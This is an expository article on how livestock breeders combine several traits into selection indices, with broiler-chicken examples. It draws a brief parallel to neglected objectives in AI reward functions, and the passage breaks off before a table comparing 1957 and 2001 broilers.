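# Lessons from livestock selection indices for adding neglected objectives to an optimization

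## How selective breeding works as an optimization

Selective breeding means choosing which animals become parents so that the next generation is, on average, closer to what people want. Farmers have done this since domestication. In the twentieth century, geneticists turned it into a calculation. Breeders measure many animals, give each a score, keep the highest scorers as parents, and repeat the process each generation. Poultry breeders have worked this way for about eighty years, and growth and egg numbers have risen enormously. Traits left out of the score, such as sound legs or tolerance of cage-mates, often got worse.

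Selective breeding is an optimization in the ordinary sense. It increases a number that represents what the breeder wants only to the extent that the breeder has defined and measured it. Developers who train AI systems to increase a score have a similar problem and a much shorter record to learn from.

### Inside a breeding company

Farmers who raise broilers (chickens for meat) or layers (hens for eggs) buy hybrids instead of breeding from their own birds. The hybrids descend from a few closed flocks, called pure lines, which breeding companies keep under strict hygiene and where all the selection happens. Neeteson, Avendaño and colleagues (2023), who work for the broiler breeder Aviagen, describe this system in *Evolutions in Commercial Meat Poultry Breeding*. Staff record more than forty items on each pure-line bird and use these with its relatives' records to pick the parents of the next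 pure-line generation.

A commercial broiler usually descends from three or four pure lines. Production and reproduction conflict genetically, so breeders long ago began specializing some lines in growth and meat and others in laying enough fertile eggs. Crossing the lines combines these traits and adds some extra vigour, which is strongest in the first crossed generation and fades afterwards.

Breeders multiply the pure lines over several generations to produce the birds kept on farms. In *Commercial selection for meat and egg production*, a review for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, Pym gives 2008 figures for the whole broiler industry of thousands to tens of thousands of birds at the top, ten million grandparents, 400 million parents and 45 billion broilers. An example for laying hens shows the effect of selecting a single bird more clearly. In *Laying hens breeding program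 from Hendrix-Genetics* (2024), published by the Dutch agricultural knowledge site Groen Kennisnet, one selected pure-line bird leads to 50 grandparents, 5,000 parents, 500,000 laying hens and 250 million eggs.

Pym and Neeteson's group both estimate that selection in a pure line takes about four years to affect farm broilers, because the birds must first be multiplied. *Genetics of gait score in broilers* (Kapell, Duggan and colleagues, 2025) uses data from four Aviagen lines, covering three to four generations hatched within three years. At that pace, a company that keeps selecting in its pure lines will have chosen four or five further sets of parents before a fault shows up on farms, unless it finds the fault sooner in its own tests.

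### Breeding value, heritability and the breeder's equation

A bird's weight depends on its genes, feed, health and luck. Breeders care about the part it passes on, which they call its breeding value. If a cockerel mates with randomly chosen hens and his chicks average 50 grams heavier than the rest of the flock, his breeding value for weight is +100 grams. Groen Kennisnet's definition includes this doubling because each chick gets only half its genes from him. Breeders can't observe a breeding value directly, so they estimate it from the bird's own measurements and those of its relatives, and increasingly from its DNA.

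Heritability (h²) is the share of the variation in a trait that is due to differences in breeding value, and it ranges from 0 to 1. In people, height is highly heritable, while hair length is barely heritable. In the four Aviagen lines, Kapell and colleagues estimated heritability at 0.36 to 0.47 for body weight and 0.14 to 0.24 for walking ability.

How far a breeder can move a trait also depends on how choosy the breeder is. A school that draws its basketball team from the taller half of its pupils gets a slightly tall team; a school that takes only the tallest in a hundred gets a very tall one. The gap between the average of the chosen parents and the average of the whole flock is the selection differential, S. Dividing S by the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread; about two thirds of a flock lies within one standard deviation of the average) gives the selection intensity,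 i, which allows comparison across traits and species. Walsh (2023), in *Short-Term Selection Response*, lists the values for a trait with a normal, bell-shaped distribution:

| Share of animals kept as parents | 50% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection intensity (i) | 0.798 | 1.400 | 1.755 | 2.063 | 2.665 |

Note the diminishing returns. Keeping a tenth as many parents, 5% instead of 50%, raises the intensity only about two and a half times.

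The breeder's equation, which Walsh credits to the American geneticist Jay Lush, joins the two quantities:

R = h² × S

R is the response, the change in the average from one generation to the next. If the chosen parents average 300 grams heavier than the flock and the heritability is 0.4, their offspring will average 120 grams heavier than the flock did. The other 180 grams of the parents' advantage came from causes they do not pass on. When heritability is near zero, even strong selection produces almost no response.

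Modest gains in each generation add up to a large change. Walsh gives the example of a trait with a heritability of 0.25 in a flock where the breeder keeps the top 5%. Each generation moves the average by about half a standard deviation, so ten generations move it by about five, which is further out than practically any animal in the original flock. This calculation assumes that heritability stays constant, but selection tends to reduce the variation it depends on.

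A more general version of the equation covers selection on any kind of evidence:

R = i × accuracy × σ_A

Here σ_A is the standard deviation of the breeding values, and accuracy is the correlation between estimated and true breeding values. When the only evidence is the animal's own measurement, accuracy equals h, the square root of heritability. More evidence improves accuracy a great deal when heritability is low. For a trait with a heritability of 0.10, *Genetic change of multiple traits* (van der Werf 2005, lecture notes) gives an accuracy of 0.32 from an animal's own record and 0.85 from the records of a hundred offspring, though the breeder has to wait for the offspring to grow up.

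### How selection on one trait moves another

Many genes affect more than one trait, so breeding values for different traits tend to go together. The genetic correlation, r_g, measures how closely, from −1 to +1. Van der Werf's examples come from all over the farmyard: fast-growing pigs have smaller litters, cows that give more milk give milk with less fat, and sheep with more wool have coarser wool. When a breeder selects on trait 1, the correlated response in trait 2 is

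CR₂ = i × h₁ × r_g × σ_A2

where h₁ is the square root of the heritability of trait 1 and σ_A2 is the standard deviation of the breeding values for trait 2. No term in this formula depends on whether anyone has measured trait 2, or wants it to change.

The estimates of Kapell and colleagues allow a realistic example. Aviagen's staff watch each bird walk and give it a gait score from 10 (best) to 45 (unable to walk), so a higher score is worse. In the heaviest of the four lines, birds average about 2.6 kilograms at five weeks, with a standard deviation of roughly 220 grams within each sex. The heritability is 0.36 for weight and 0.16 for gait score, and the genetic correlation between them is 0.48: birds with genes for more weight tend to have genes for worse walking. Now suppose the company ignored gait, ranked the birds on weight alone and kept the top 20% of each sex. The selection intensity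 is 1.4, and each generation would bring

- in weight, 1.4 × 0.36 × 220 g ≈ 111 g more;
- in gait score, 1.4 × 0.6 × 0.48 ≈ 0.40 genetic standard deviations worse.

(The 0.6 is the square root of 0.36.) The genetic standard deviation for gait is 0.4 (the square root of 0.16) times the standard deviation an observer sees among the birds, so the visible shift is about 0.16 of an observed standard deviation per generation, which is small enough to miss in any one year. Over ten generations, if the parameters held, the shift would come to 1.6 standard deviations.

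Ranking the same birds on gait alone, at the same intensity, would improve the gait score by 1.4 × 0.16 ≈ 0.22 of a standard deviation per generation. Selection on weight therefore worsens gait about 70% as fast as selection on gait alone could improve it, and undoing four generations of the damage would take about three generations of selection on gait alone. The damage is this large partly because weight is the more heritable of the two traits and so is easy to select on.

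This is an illustration, not the history of that line. Aviagen has included gait score in its selection since 2011, and Neeteson and colleagues report that gait in the company's Ross 308 broiler improved steadily from 2016 to 2022. Kapell and colleagues stress that, with a correlation of this size, some birds still have good breeding values for both weight and walking, and a breeder who looks for them can improve both traits at once. That seems right, but the breeder has to look for those birds, because a ranking on weight alone gives no advantage to a heavy bird that walks well over an equally heavy bird that walks badly.

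### Goal, criterion and test environment

In everyday talk about "what breeders select for", people conflate three things. The breeding goal is the set of traits the breeder wants to change, each with a weight. The selection criterion is what the breeder measures and ranks candidates on, usually a score that combines several measurements. The test environment is the housing, feed, flockmates and disease exposure the birds have while staff measure them. A breeder can leave something out of any of the three, and correcting the omission in one does not correct it in the others.

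The most obvious way to neglect a trait is to leave it out of the breeding goal, and measuring the trait does not fix that. Van der Werf shows this with beef cattle, where heavier calves also tend to eat more. Selecting on weight alone at an intensity of 1 raises weight by 6.80 kilograms and daily feed intake by 0.32 kilograms. If the breeder also records feed intake but still aims only to increase weight, the best score for that goal gives feed intake a positive coefficient, because a bigger appetite suggests genes for growth. Weight then rises by 6.93 kilograms, barely more than before, and feed intake by about 0.40. The extra measurement makes the neglected trait worse because the breeder uses it to predict weight and assigns no cost to the feed.

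The opposite failure occurs when a trait is in the goal but barely represented in the criterion. Some traits are expensive to record, some appear late in life, and some, such as egg production, appear in only one sex. The company has to kill a broiler to weigh its breast muscle, so Kapell and colleagues have those weights only for birds that the company had already rejected as parents. Breeders fill such gaps with predictor traits, such as an ultrasound scan of the live bird's breast. Where no good predictor exists, the estimated breeding values are inaccurate and lie close together, so the trait has little influence on the ranking. Even if a breeder gives the trait a high value in the goal, it can improve slowly, or get worse if it is unfavourably correlated with a better-measured trait.

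The test environment is the easiest of the three to overlook. Companies keep their pure lines nearly free of disease, because an infection could destroy a line or spread from it to farms around the world, but commercial farms are dirtier. In *Use of genomic information to exploit genotype-by-environment interactions for body weight*, Chu, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2019) analysed records from about 70,000 birds of the breeding company Cobb-Vantress, which had split families between a bio-secure site and ordinary commercial conditions. They treated weight in the two environments as separate traits and found a genetic correlation of only 0.48 to 0.54 between them. Neeteson and colleagues report correlations of 0.4 to 0.7 at Aviagen.

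The formula for correlated response applies unchanged, with weight at the clean site as trait 1 and weight on the farm as trait 2. If the two are equally heritable and their correlation is 0.5, a breeder who tests only at the clean site improves farm weight half as much as the same effort would under farm conditions. This loss occurs even though the goal is right and the scales are accurate. *Selective genotyping strategies for a sib test scheme* recommends that breeders record families in both environments when the correlation is below 0.8.

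Breeders must still take the parents from the clean site, but they can raise the parents' brothers and sisters under harsher conditions to see how the family performs there, as Aviagen began doing with broilers in 2000. Social conditions raise a similar difficulty. Breeders used to measure how efficiently a broiler turns feed into weight by housing it alone in a cage, although its offspring would live in a crowd. Pym describes how some companies moved to group pens on the floor, with a transponder on each bird and feeders that record what it eats.

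### Terms from AI and a shared equation

In AI, a reward function is the score that training pushes a system to increase. For example, chatbot developers might collect people's ratings of the chatbot's answers and adjust it to produce answers with higher ratings. The ratings are a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what the developers want (real helpfulness) but may leave part of it out. Developers often have several objectives, such as answers that are helpful, harmless and short. To train on all of them, developers score each one and let every score influence the adjustments, most simply through a weighted sum. A neglected objective is something of value that the sum omits or underweights.

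The two fields can be compared at all because the step that selection takes and the step that many training methods take have the same mathematical form. The standard equation for selection on many traits, which the biologist Russell Lande published in the 1970s, is

Δz̄ = G ∇ln W̄

The left side is the change in the trait averages over one generation. On the right, ∇ln W̄ is the slope of reproductive success with respect to each trait, and in a breeding company the breeder decides which birds reproduce. G is a table of the traits' genetic variances and covariances. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, calls the equation "literally gradient ascent", which is the method of improving a score by repeatedly stepping in the direction in which it rises. In the broiler example, when a breeder selects on weight alone, the slope for gait is zero, but gait still changes because G contains the covariance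 between gait and weight.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends the parallel to most algorithms used to train neural networks. In his scheme, each algorithm multiplies a push toward better performance by a matrix that rescales and redirects it, then adds terms for momentum and noise. In natural selection the matrix is the covariance among traits; in other methods it comes from the curvature of the score or from the history of earlier steps. Frank describes this as a mathematical structure and "not an empirical hypothesis". It gives breeders and AI researchers a common notation, but separate tests would have to show whether a remedy that worked on chickens would work on a neural network.

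## The selection index, 1936–1959

Each bird either becomes a parent or doesn't, so a breeder who cares about several traits has to combine them into one ranking. For a long time, people did this by eye. *Selection on Net Merit to Improve Lifetime Profit* (VanRaden, 2004) quotes two dairy researchers who complained in 1930 that cattle judging rested on "superficial observations" and on handed-down theories, many with little evidence. Between 1936 and 1959, a few statisticians and breeders developed the selection index to replace judging by eye. The index is a weighted sum of an animal's measurements, with weights derived from the breeder's aims and the flock's genetics.

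An earlier formula, by Pearl and Surface, divided a weighted sum of the traits a breeder wanted more of by a weighted sum of the traits the breeder wanted less of. Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa (2022) explain in *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection* that the weights were arbitrary and nothing ensured that the result would predict an animal's genetic merit well.

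A breeder wants to improve a weighted sum of breeding values, which nobody can observe. In *A discriminant function for plant selection* (1936), the plant breeder H. Fairfield Smith predicted this sum from a weighted sum of measurements, choosing the weights on the measurements to make the prediction as close as possible.

Jay Lush and his student Lanoy Hazel brought the method to livestock. Their 1942 paper, *The efficiency of three methods of selection*, compared the index with the two methods breeders already used. Hazel's *The genetic basis for constructing selection indexes* (1943) listed the constants a breeder must know: the relative economic value, standard deviation and heritability of each trait, and the phenotypic and genetic correlations between each pair. A phenotypic correlation is the ordinary correlation between two measurements on the same animals. Two traits need 8 constants,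 ten need 120, and forty, roughly the number of items Aviagen's staff record on each pure-line bird, would need 1,680.

### Three ways to select for several traits

In tandem selection, the oldest method, breeders improve one trait for some generations, then turn to the next. In a second method, independent culling levels, they set a minimum standard for each trait and reject any animal that fails one, however good it is otherwise. The third method is the index, which Hazel and Lush called the total score.

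The simplest case for comparing index selection with single-trait selection has n traits that are uncorrelated, equally variable, equally heritable and equally valuable. The index is then the sum of the n measurements. If each has standard deviation σ, the sum has standard deviation √n × σ, because independent variations partly cancel. Selection at intensity i therefore raises the average sum among the chosen parents by i × √n × σ. The n traits share this gain equally, so each rises by i × σ/√n, whereas selection on one trait alone would have raised it by i × σ. Each trait in the index therefore improves at 1/√n of its single-trait rate, which is half the rate with four traits and a third with nine.

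Adding traits slows progress on each one by this much, whether the added traits are important or frivolous. The other two methods slow it more. Under tandem selection, the breeder selects for each trait in only one generation out of n, so on average it improves at 1/n of the rate it would if selected alone. With minimum standards, the breeder has to loosen each standard as more are added, or too few animals pass them all. A breeder who keeps 1% of the birds can demand the top tenth on each of two traits, but with ten traits has to accept the top 63% on each. The table shows the average selection intensity per generation on each trait when the breeder keeps 1% of the flock.

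| Method | 2 traits | 10 traits |
|---|---|---|
| One trait at a time | 1.33 | 0.27 |
| Minimum standards | 1.75 | 0.60 |
| Index | 1.88 | 0.84 |

With two traits, selecting by minimum standards works nearly as well as the index, but with ten it works much less well. Young (1961), in *A further examination of the relative efficiency of three methods of selection*, repeated the comparison with fewer simplifying assumptions. Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa report that Young, like Hazel and Lush, found that the index produced the largest response.

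A breeder can apply each minimum standard as soon as the trait appears and save the expense of raising and measuring the rejects. Minimum standards also prevent a strength in one trait from offsetting a defect in another. The index performs better because it allows such compensation, keeping a bird that is superb in one trait and slightly deficient in another, which a minimum standard would reject. But it can also keep a bird with bad legs because the bird grows very fast.

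### Deriving the weights

Write x for an animal's measurements, each as a deviation from the flock average, and g for its breeding values. The breeder supplies the economic weights a, one for each trait in the breeding goal. The two sums are

H = a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + … (merit)

I = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … (the index)

The task is to find the coefficients b. Two tables of numbers are needed:

- P holds the variances of the measurements and the covariances between them. It describes how the birds differ as an observer sees them.
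- G holds the covariances between each measurement and each breeding value. It describes how much an observed difference reveals about what a bird will pass on. When the measured traits are also the traits in the goal, this is the same G as in Lande's equation.

A natural criterion is to make the average squared gap between H and I as small as possible. In matrix notation (a prime turns a column of numbers into a row) that average is

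Var(H) + b′Pb − 2b′Ga

The first term does not depend on b. Setting the slope of the rest to zero gives Pb = Ga, and so

b = P⁻¹Ga

The same coefficients give the highest possible correlation between index and merit. They also give the largest gain in merit, because the gain equals selection intensity times this correlation times the spread in merit.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Ga shows how strongly each measurement is associated with merit, given the value the breeder has put on each trait. Multiplying by P⁻¹ corrects for overlap among the measurements. A bird's weights at five and six weeks, for example, carry much the same information, and without this correction the index would count it twice.

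An equivalent two-step method first estimates each trait's breeding value from all the measurements together, then adds up the estimates, each multiplied by its economic weight. Van der Werf finds this much easier to explain to farmers. Hazel and colleagues, in *The Selection Index* (1994), recommend applying the economic weights only in the second step, partly because this allows a fair comparison between animals of different ages with different amounts of data.

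### A worked example: weight and leg soundness

An invented flock has two traits, body weight and leg soundness, and more of each is better. Both have a phenotypic standard deviation of 1, so all gains below are in standard deviations. Weight has a heritability of 0.4 and soundness 0.1. The phenotypic correlation is 0, so a plot of the birds would show no relation between weight and soundness, but the genetic correlation is −0.24. The selection intensity is 1.

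With these numbers P has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and it drops out of the formula. The genetic covariance is −0.24 × √(0.4 × 0.1) = −0.048, so

b₁ = 0.4a₁ − 0.048a₂ (the coefficient on measured weight)

b₂ = −0.048a₁ + 0.1a₂ (the coefficient on measured soundness)

The standard deviation of the index is √(b₁² + b₂²). Each generation, weight changes by (0.4b₁ − 0.048b₂) divided by that standard deviation, and soundness changes by (−0.048b₁ + 0.1b₂) divided by it.

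| Economic weights (weight, soundness) | b₁ | b₂ | Change in weight | Change in soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.400 | −0.048 | +0.403 | −0.060 |
| (1, 1) | 0.352 | 0.052 | +0.389 | −0.033 |
| (1, 1.95) | 0.306 | 0.147 | +0.340 | 0.000 |

In the first row, the breeder cares only about weight, and soundness falls by 0.060 a generation. It would have fallen by 0.048 if the breeder had never recorded it. The index gives soundness a negative coefficient because bad legs are weak evidence of genes for growth. Of two equally heavy birds, it therefore ranks the one with worse legs higher. Van der Werf's example of beef cattle and their feed shows the same effect.

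Surprisingly, soundness still gets worse in the second row, at more than half the earlier rate, even though the breeder now values a standard deviation of soundness as much as a standard deviation of weight. Weight is more heritable, so its estimated breeding values are spread about 3.6 times as widely as those for soundness, and it still determines most of the ranking. The index raises total merit faster than any other ranking would, as the breeder intended, but it does so through a large gain in weight and a small loss in soundness.

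Astuti found a similar pattern in a thesis on selection for body weight and egg production, in which a unit of body weight was worth 25 times as much as a unit of egg production. Egg production declined under the index, and it declined least where the negative genetic correlation was weakest.

Average soundness stops falling only when its economic weight reaches 1.95. Body weight then increases by 0.340 per generation instead of 0.403, about 16% less. Even with this index, individual birds with poor soundness can still rank highly. A bird three standard deviations above average in body weight and two below in soundness would be in the top 4%.

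Suppose the breeder keeps soundness in the goal but nobody records it. The index then contains only measured weight, with the coefficient 0.4a₁ − 0.048a₂. This is 0.400 at the weights (1, 0) and 0.306 at (1, 1.95). Both coefficients are positive, so they rank the birds in the same order. The breeder keeps the same birds under either goal, and weight gains 0.400 while soundness loses 0.048. The coefficient turns negative only when the weight on soundness passes 8.3, and the breeder then selects the lightest birds. No value of a₂ lets the breeder raise body weight without reducing soundness.

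### Where economic weights came from

The 1.95 has to come from outside the mathematics. Hazel defined a trait's economic value as the extra profit a farmer earns from one more unit of the trait. In practice, a breeder writes an equation for profit and calculates how profit changes when one trait changes and the others stay constant. DairyNZ's *Economic values* still defines the weights for New Zealand's dairy cows this way.

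A rabbit farm shows the method. Blasco, in *Quantitative Genetics, Prediction and Selection Theory*, writes the profit on one rabbit, in euros, as

profit = 2 × live weight − 0.3 × feed eaten − 64/n − fixed costs

where the 64 is the cost of keeping the mother and n is the number of kits over which she spreads it. A kilogram of live weight is worth €2 and a kilogram of feed −€0.30. With 40 kits per mother, one more kit saves 64/40², or about 4 cents per rabbit. At 50 kits, another one would save less than 3 cents. Successful selection therefore changes the weights that guided it, as do prices, and Blasco advises recalculating them often. DairyNZ does so every year, using five-year averages.

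The equation has no term for whether the rabbit can walk comfortably, so its slope with respect to comfort is zero, and so is comfort's economic weight. In a broiler, lameness would get some weight through the birds that die or that the slaughterhouse rejects, but none for the pain of birds that can still be sold. A company could follow Hazel's method faithfully and end up close to the first row of the table. The original method had no way to weight traits without a market price, though breeders later found ways to do so.

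A trait that cost farmers money could still get no weight in an index if nobody had evaluated it. The US Department of Agriculture's first economic index for dairy cattle, in 1971, estimated gross income from milk and fat alone. When cows failed to become pregnant, their owners lost milk and spent money on labour and semen, but the department did not add fertility until 2003. VanRaden reports that fertility declined steadily in the meantime because of its unfavourable correlation with yield. Between 1990 and 2000, the breeding value for daughters' pregnancy rate fell by one percentage point, while the breeding value for protein rose by 33 kilograms. He thinks including fertility in the selection index might have reduced or prevented the decline.

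Lush anticipated part of this problem in 1960, when he discussed whether to select for milk protein before the market paid for it. He argued that breeders had to try to use the prices of ten or twenty years ahead, although doing so "would require prophetic ability of a high order". The department added protein to its index in the later 1970s.

### Holding a trait still: the restricted index

In *Restricted selection indices* (1959), the statistician Oscar Kempthorne and the poultry geneticist Arne Nordskog showed how to protect a trait without assigning it an economic value. The breeder chooses a trait whose average must not change, and the calculation finds the index that raises merit fastest while keeping that average constant.

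In the worked example, soundness does not change if −0.048b₁ + 0.1b₂ = 0, so b₂ must be 0.48 times b₁. The third row of the table satisfies this (0.147 is 0.48 times 0.306). The restricted index is therefore the same as the ordinary index with weights (1, 1.95).

This is no accident of the numbers. The standard way to maximize something under a constraint is to add a multiplier, usually written λ, for the constrained quantity. Here that turns the equation Pb = Ga into

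Pb = G(a + λe)

where e has a 1 for soundness and a 0 for weight. The solution has the same form as before, with λ added to the economic weight of soundness. A breeder who starts from (1, 0) gets λ = 1.95. One who starts from (1, 1) gets λ = 0.95, and both end up ranking the birds identically. A restriction therefore implies a weight, whether or not the breeder ever works it out. In a flock whose weights have a standard deviation of 220 grams, like the Aviagen line described earlier, the breeder who insists on unchanged soundness has priced one standard deviation of it at about 430 grams of bird.

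When the genetic correlation becomes less favourable, a fixed weight leaves the neglected trait worse off, while a restriction reduces the gain in the favoured trait. Suppose the correlation is −0.48, the size that Kapell and colleagues estimated between body weight and poor walking in that line. If the breeder puts the new correlation into G but keeps the fixed weight of 1.95 on soundness, soundness falls again, by 0.045 per generation. A restricted index recalculated with the new correlation holds soundness steady, but the implied weight on soundness rises to 2.50 and body weight gains only 0.222, a loss of 46% instead of 16%. Designers of AI rewards face a similar choice when they decide whether to penalize a second score or set a limit on it.

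A restriction can fail if the estimates used to calculate it are wrong. If the true correlation is −0.48 but the breeder calculates the restriction with −0.24, soundness falls by 0.043 a generation, although the predicted change is zero. If nobody records soundness, the only index that satisfies the restriction has a coefficient of zero on weight, which means the breeder chooses parents at random.

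Minimum standards can achieve a similar result more crudely. Suppose the breeder of the original flock rejects the third of the birds with the worst legs and keeps the heaviest 30% of the rest, so that a fifth of the flock become parents. Average soundness then stays about level, and the gain in weight is only about 8% smaller than with a restricted index that keeps as many birds. The minimum standard also rejects every bird with very bad legs.

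### Starting from the change wanted

Pesek and Baker extended the idea in 1969 with a "desired gains" index, in which the breeder states the wanted change in every trait, as a list d, and solves for the coefficients. Since the changes are proportional to Gb, the breeder sets Gb = d and gets b = G⁻¹d. *Selection index for genetic improvement of beef performance in Huaxi cattle* (2026) describes a recent application that starts from the breeder's list of intended genetic changes.

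The breeder can choose the ratio between the gains but not their speed. In the invented flock, a breeder who wants ten units of weight for every unit of soundness gets 0.275 units of weight and 0.028 of soundness per generation. One who wants equal gains gets 0.080 of each, so weight improves at only a fifth of its original rate.

Like a restriction, a list of desired gains d implies a set of economic weights, a = G⁻¹PG⁻¹d. The ten-to-one request implies an economic weight of 2.74 on soundness, and equal gains imply 5.13. A breeder who would never agree that soundness is worth five times as much as weight might well ask for equal progress in both because it sounds fair. It's worth calculating the implied economic weights before committing to a list of desired gains.

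*How economic weights translate into genetic and phenotypic progress, and vice versa* (2023) shows that weights and gains are closely linked in a real breeding goal with eight groups of dairy traits. A higher weight on milk speeds up progress in milk but slows it in longevity, fertility and health. A higher weight on longevity speeds up progress in all three of those traits and slows it in milk.

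*Combining genomic prediction and multi-trait indices through stochastic simulations* (2026) simulated thirty years of breeding a grain crop for more yield, less chalky grain and roughly stable plant height. Height rose by about 6.0 units under the Smith–Hazel index and 4.2 under the desired-gains index, which therefore reduced the unwanted increase by about 30% but did not prevent it. Yield was slightly higher with desired gains, but chalkiness fell less.

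### Errors, disputed weights and slippage

By the time C. Y. Lin reviewed index selection in 1978, its weaknesses were familiar: breeders estimate the constants with error, selection changes them, and people disagree about the economic weights.

Errors in the estimates do little harm to total merit but a great deal to small traits. Suppose the breeder of the invented flock uses the weights (1, 1) and wrongly believes that the genetic correlation is zero. The resulting index raises merit only half a percent more slowly than the best possible index. But soundness declines by 0.022 per generation, although the breeder expects it to improve by 0.024. The breeder also overestimates the gain in merit, expecting 0.412 when the true gain is 0.354. Hazel and colleagues warned of this kind of overestimate. A breeder who checks only total merit will see a smaller gain than expected and may not notice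 that soundness is declining.

Some breeders have avoided the genetic constants by using Williams's base index, which applies the economic weights directly to the measurements. With weights (1, 1) in the invented flock, the gain in merit is a fifth smaller than under the Smith–Hazel index, but soundness rises by 0.037 a generation instead of falling. Unlike the Smith–Hazel index, the base index doesn't discount soundness for its low heritability. Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa note that nobody has shown the base index to maximize the correlation with merit. That criticism is fair if the economic weights are right, but weaker if they undervalue the trait that is hard to improve.

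The weights are often chosen less scientifically than the formula that uses them. VanRaden writes that committees often settle trait values by consensus. In his table, milk volume had 52% of the emphasis in the US index of 1971 and −2% in a 1984 version based on the price of cheese. In the 1980s, Brascamp, Smith and Guy showed in *Derivation of economic weights from profit equations* that the weights also depend on the base used for the profit. On Blasco's farm, if each rabbit makes a profit of €1, an extra kit counts for about 60% more, relative to a kilogram of live weight, when the breeder calculates profit per mother instead of per rabbit.

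Blasco considers the index fairly robust to errors in economic weights, whereas VanRaden holds that choosing the right direction matters more for real progress than accuracy or intensity. Both can be right. If the true weights in the invented flock are (1, 1), a breeder who leaves soundness out loses only 3.5% of the possible gain in merit. But if breeders disagree about whether a trait should increase or decrease, as VanRaden says they do about cow size, some of them are selecting in the wrong direction.

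Malcolm and Shephard (2020) object to setting an industry-wide price for a trait. They argue that a trait's value is unique to each farm, and they call it "spurious" to treat an index of average values as additional profit to the business. Cole and colleagues (2021), in *The future of selection decisions*, agree that no single objective suits every herd, but they still see general principles for building an index. The objection is more useful to a farmer choosing a bull than to a poultry company that has to pick one set of parents for thousands of farms.

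Selection also changes the genetics it relies on. Blasco's lectures cover the Bulmer effect, in which selection creates negative associations between favourable genes. The same thing happens between traits in an index. If a breeder keeps the top 20% of birds on the sum of two uncorrelated traits, each with a heritability of 0.4, the genetic correlation between the traits is about −0.08 one generation later. A bird can reach a high total by being very good in either trait, so the chosen parents that are better in one tend to be worse in the other. A breeder who keeps using the old estimates will therefore expect too much progress.

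Poultry breeders were already seeing smaller gains than expected. At the start of the 1950s, Lerner and Dempster argued in *Attenuation of Genetic Progress Under Continued Selection in Poultry* that progress can falter long before a flock runs out of genetic variation. The geneticist Gordon Dickerson named the shortfall in the title of his 1955 paper, *Genetic slippage in response to selection for multiple objectives*.

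## Broilers selected for growth, 1940s–1990s

Until the 1940s, chicken meat in the United States was mostly a by-product of egg production. Farmers ate or sold male chicks and hens that had stopped laying, and breeders selected for egg numbers. McKenna (2018), in *The Surprising Origin of Chicken as a Dietary Staple*, traces the change to a meeting in November 1944, where Howard Pierce, head of poultry research at the supermarket chain A&P, said that someone ought to develop a chicken with a breast like a turkey's. By the next summer, A&P and the US Department of Agriculture were organizing a contest to produce one.

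### The Chicken of Tomorrow

The Chicken of Tomorrow contest ran through state and regional rounds to a national final in 1948. The final was a well-designed test of genetic merit. Each of the 40 finalists sent 720 eggs to the same hatchery. Staff picked 400 chicks per breeder at random, raised all the batches under the same conditions for twelve weeks, and used codes to hide which breeder each batch came from.

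The judges scored 50 carcasses from each breeder on 18 criteria, including, according to McKenna, body structure, skin colour, how early the feathers had grown in and how efficiently the bird had turned feed into muscle. The organizers also had a wax model of the ideal carcass, with a broad breast and plump legs. According to Laatsch's *The "Chicken of Tomorrow"*, White Plymouth Rocks from Arbor Acres in Connecticut came first for their carcasses, helped by their white feathers, while a red-feathered cross from the Vantress hatchery in California came first for economy of production, meaning live weight and feed efficiency. Vantress won the overall title. Admirers praised the winners for reaching four pounds in twelve weeks on twelve pounds of feed.

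Staff monitored the chicks' health, but no bird lived past twelve weeks, so nothing about adult life could be scored. Fertility mattered only because a breeder needed enough hens to supply the eggs.

The winner received $5,000. *Breeders To Compete In Chicken Contest*, a newspaper item from that spring, rightly forecast that sales after the contest would be a "virtual gold mine". According to *Making Meat*, Boyd's history of the industry, more than two thirds of American commercial broilers carried the bloodlines of prize winners by the early 1950s. Vantress won again in 1951, and by 1959 the company held 60% of the market for male breeding birds. The offspring of these hybrids varied too much for farmers to breed their own replacements, so a handful of firms came to set the breeding goal for nearly the whole country.

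Those firms had strong reasons to pursue growth. Feed was the largest cost of raising a broiler, and a bird that reached market weight sooner used less of it just to stay alive. Breeders worked on thin margins and could quickly lose customers if a rival's birds grew faster. Weight was also easy to measure and fairly heritable. Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, conclude that poultry breeders had selected "almost for one trait only", body weight at a given age. Changes in the market later gave breeders a reason to select for breast meat as well. In 1962, American companies sold 83% of their broilers whole; by 2005 they sold 11% whole and the rest as parts or processed products, for which breast meat was the most valuable ingredient.

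### Old and new birds on the same feed

A few research stations kept flocks from earlier decades and bred them without selection. Martin Zuidhof, a poultry scientist at the University of Alberta, used two of these flocks, unselected since 1957 and 1978, to measure what breeders had achieved. For a study published in 2014, his team raised 180 chicks from each flock alongside 180 Ross 308 broilers, a commercial strain as it stood in 2005. All three strains lived in the same barn, in four pens each, and ate the same modern diets for 56 days.

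| Strain | Weight at 56 days | Feed per gram of weight gained, to 42 days | Feed per gram of breast meat, days 22–56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 905 g | 2.88 g | 28.2 g |
| 1978 | 1,808 g | 1.90 g | 17.0 g |
| 2005 | 4,202 g | 1.67 g | 9.4 g |

The 2005 birds weighed 4.6 times as much as the 1957 birds. Weight at six weeks rose at a compound rate of 3.3% a year over those 48 years. The feed figures somewhat overstate the progress, because the 1957 birds spilled a good deal of their feed.

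The breast changed later than the rest of the bird. At a given body weight, the 1978 strain had no more of the main breast muscle than the 1957 strain. The increase came after 1978, as the trade in parts expanded, and by 2005 that muscle's share of the bird at six weeks was 79% larger in males and 85% larger in females. It seems that selection for weight produced bigger chickens of much the same shape, and that the breast grew relative to the body once breeders selected for it.

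Zuidhof's team also considered changes that breeders had not intended. They thought the growing difference in breast size between the sexes was harmless, but they expected breeders to face problems with muscles and skeletons, immune responses and the welfare of parent birds for the foreseeable future. Their experiment measured growth and carcasses, so it could not show how common these problems were. In their photographs, the 1957 birds stand more upright, while the modern birds stand with their legs further apart and their heads drawn back, probably to balance a heavier breast.

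Because every bird ate modern feed, the experiment left open how much of the historical increase came from better diets. Gerald Havenstein and colleagues at North Carolina State University had tackled that question by raising old and new strains on old and new feed. *Growth, Livability, and Feed Conversion of 1957 Versus 2001 Broilers* (2003) gives these average weights at 42 days:

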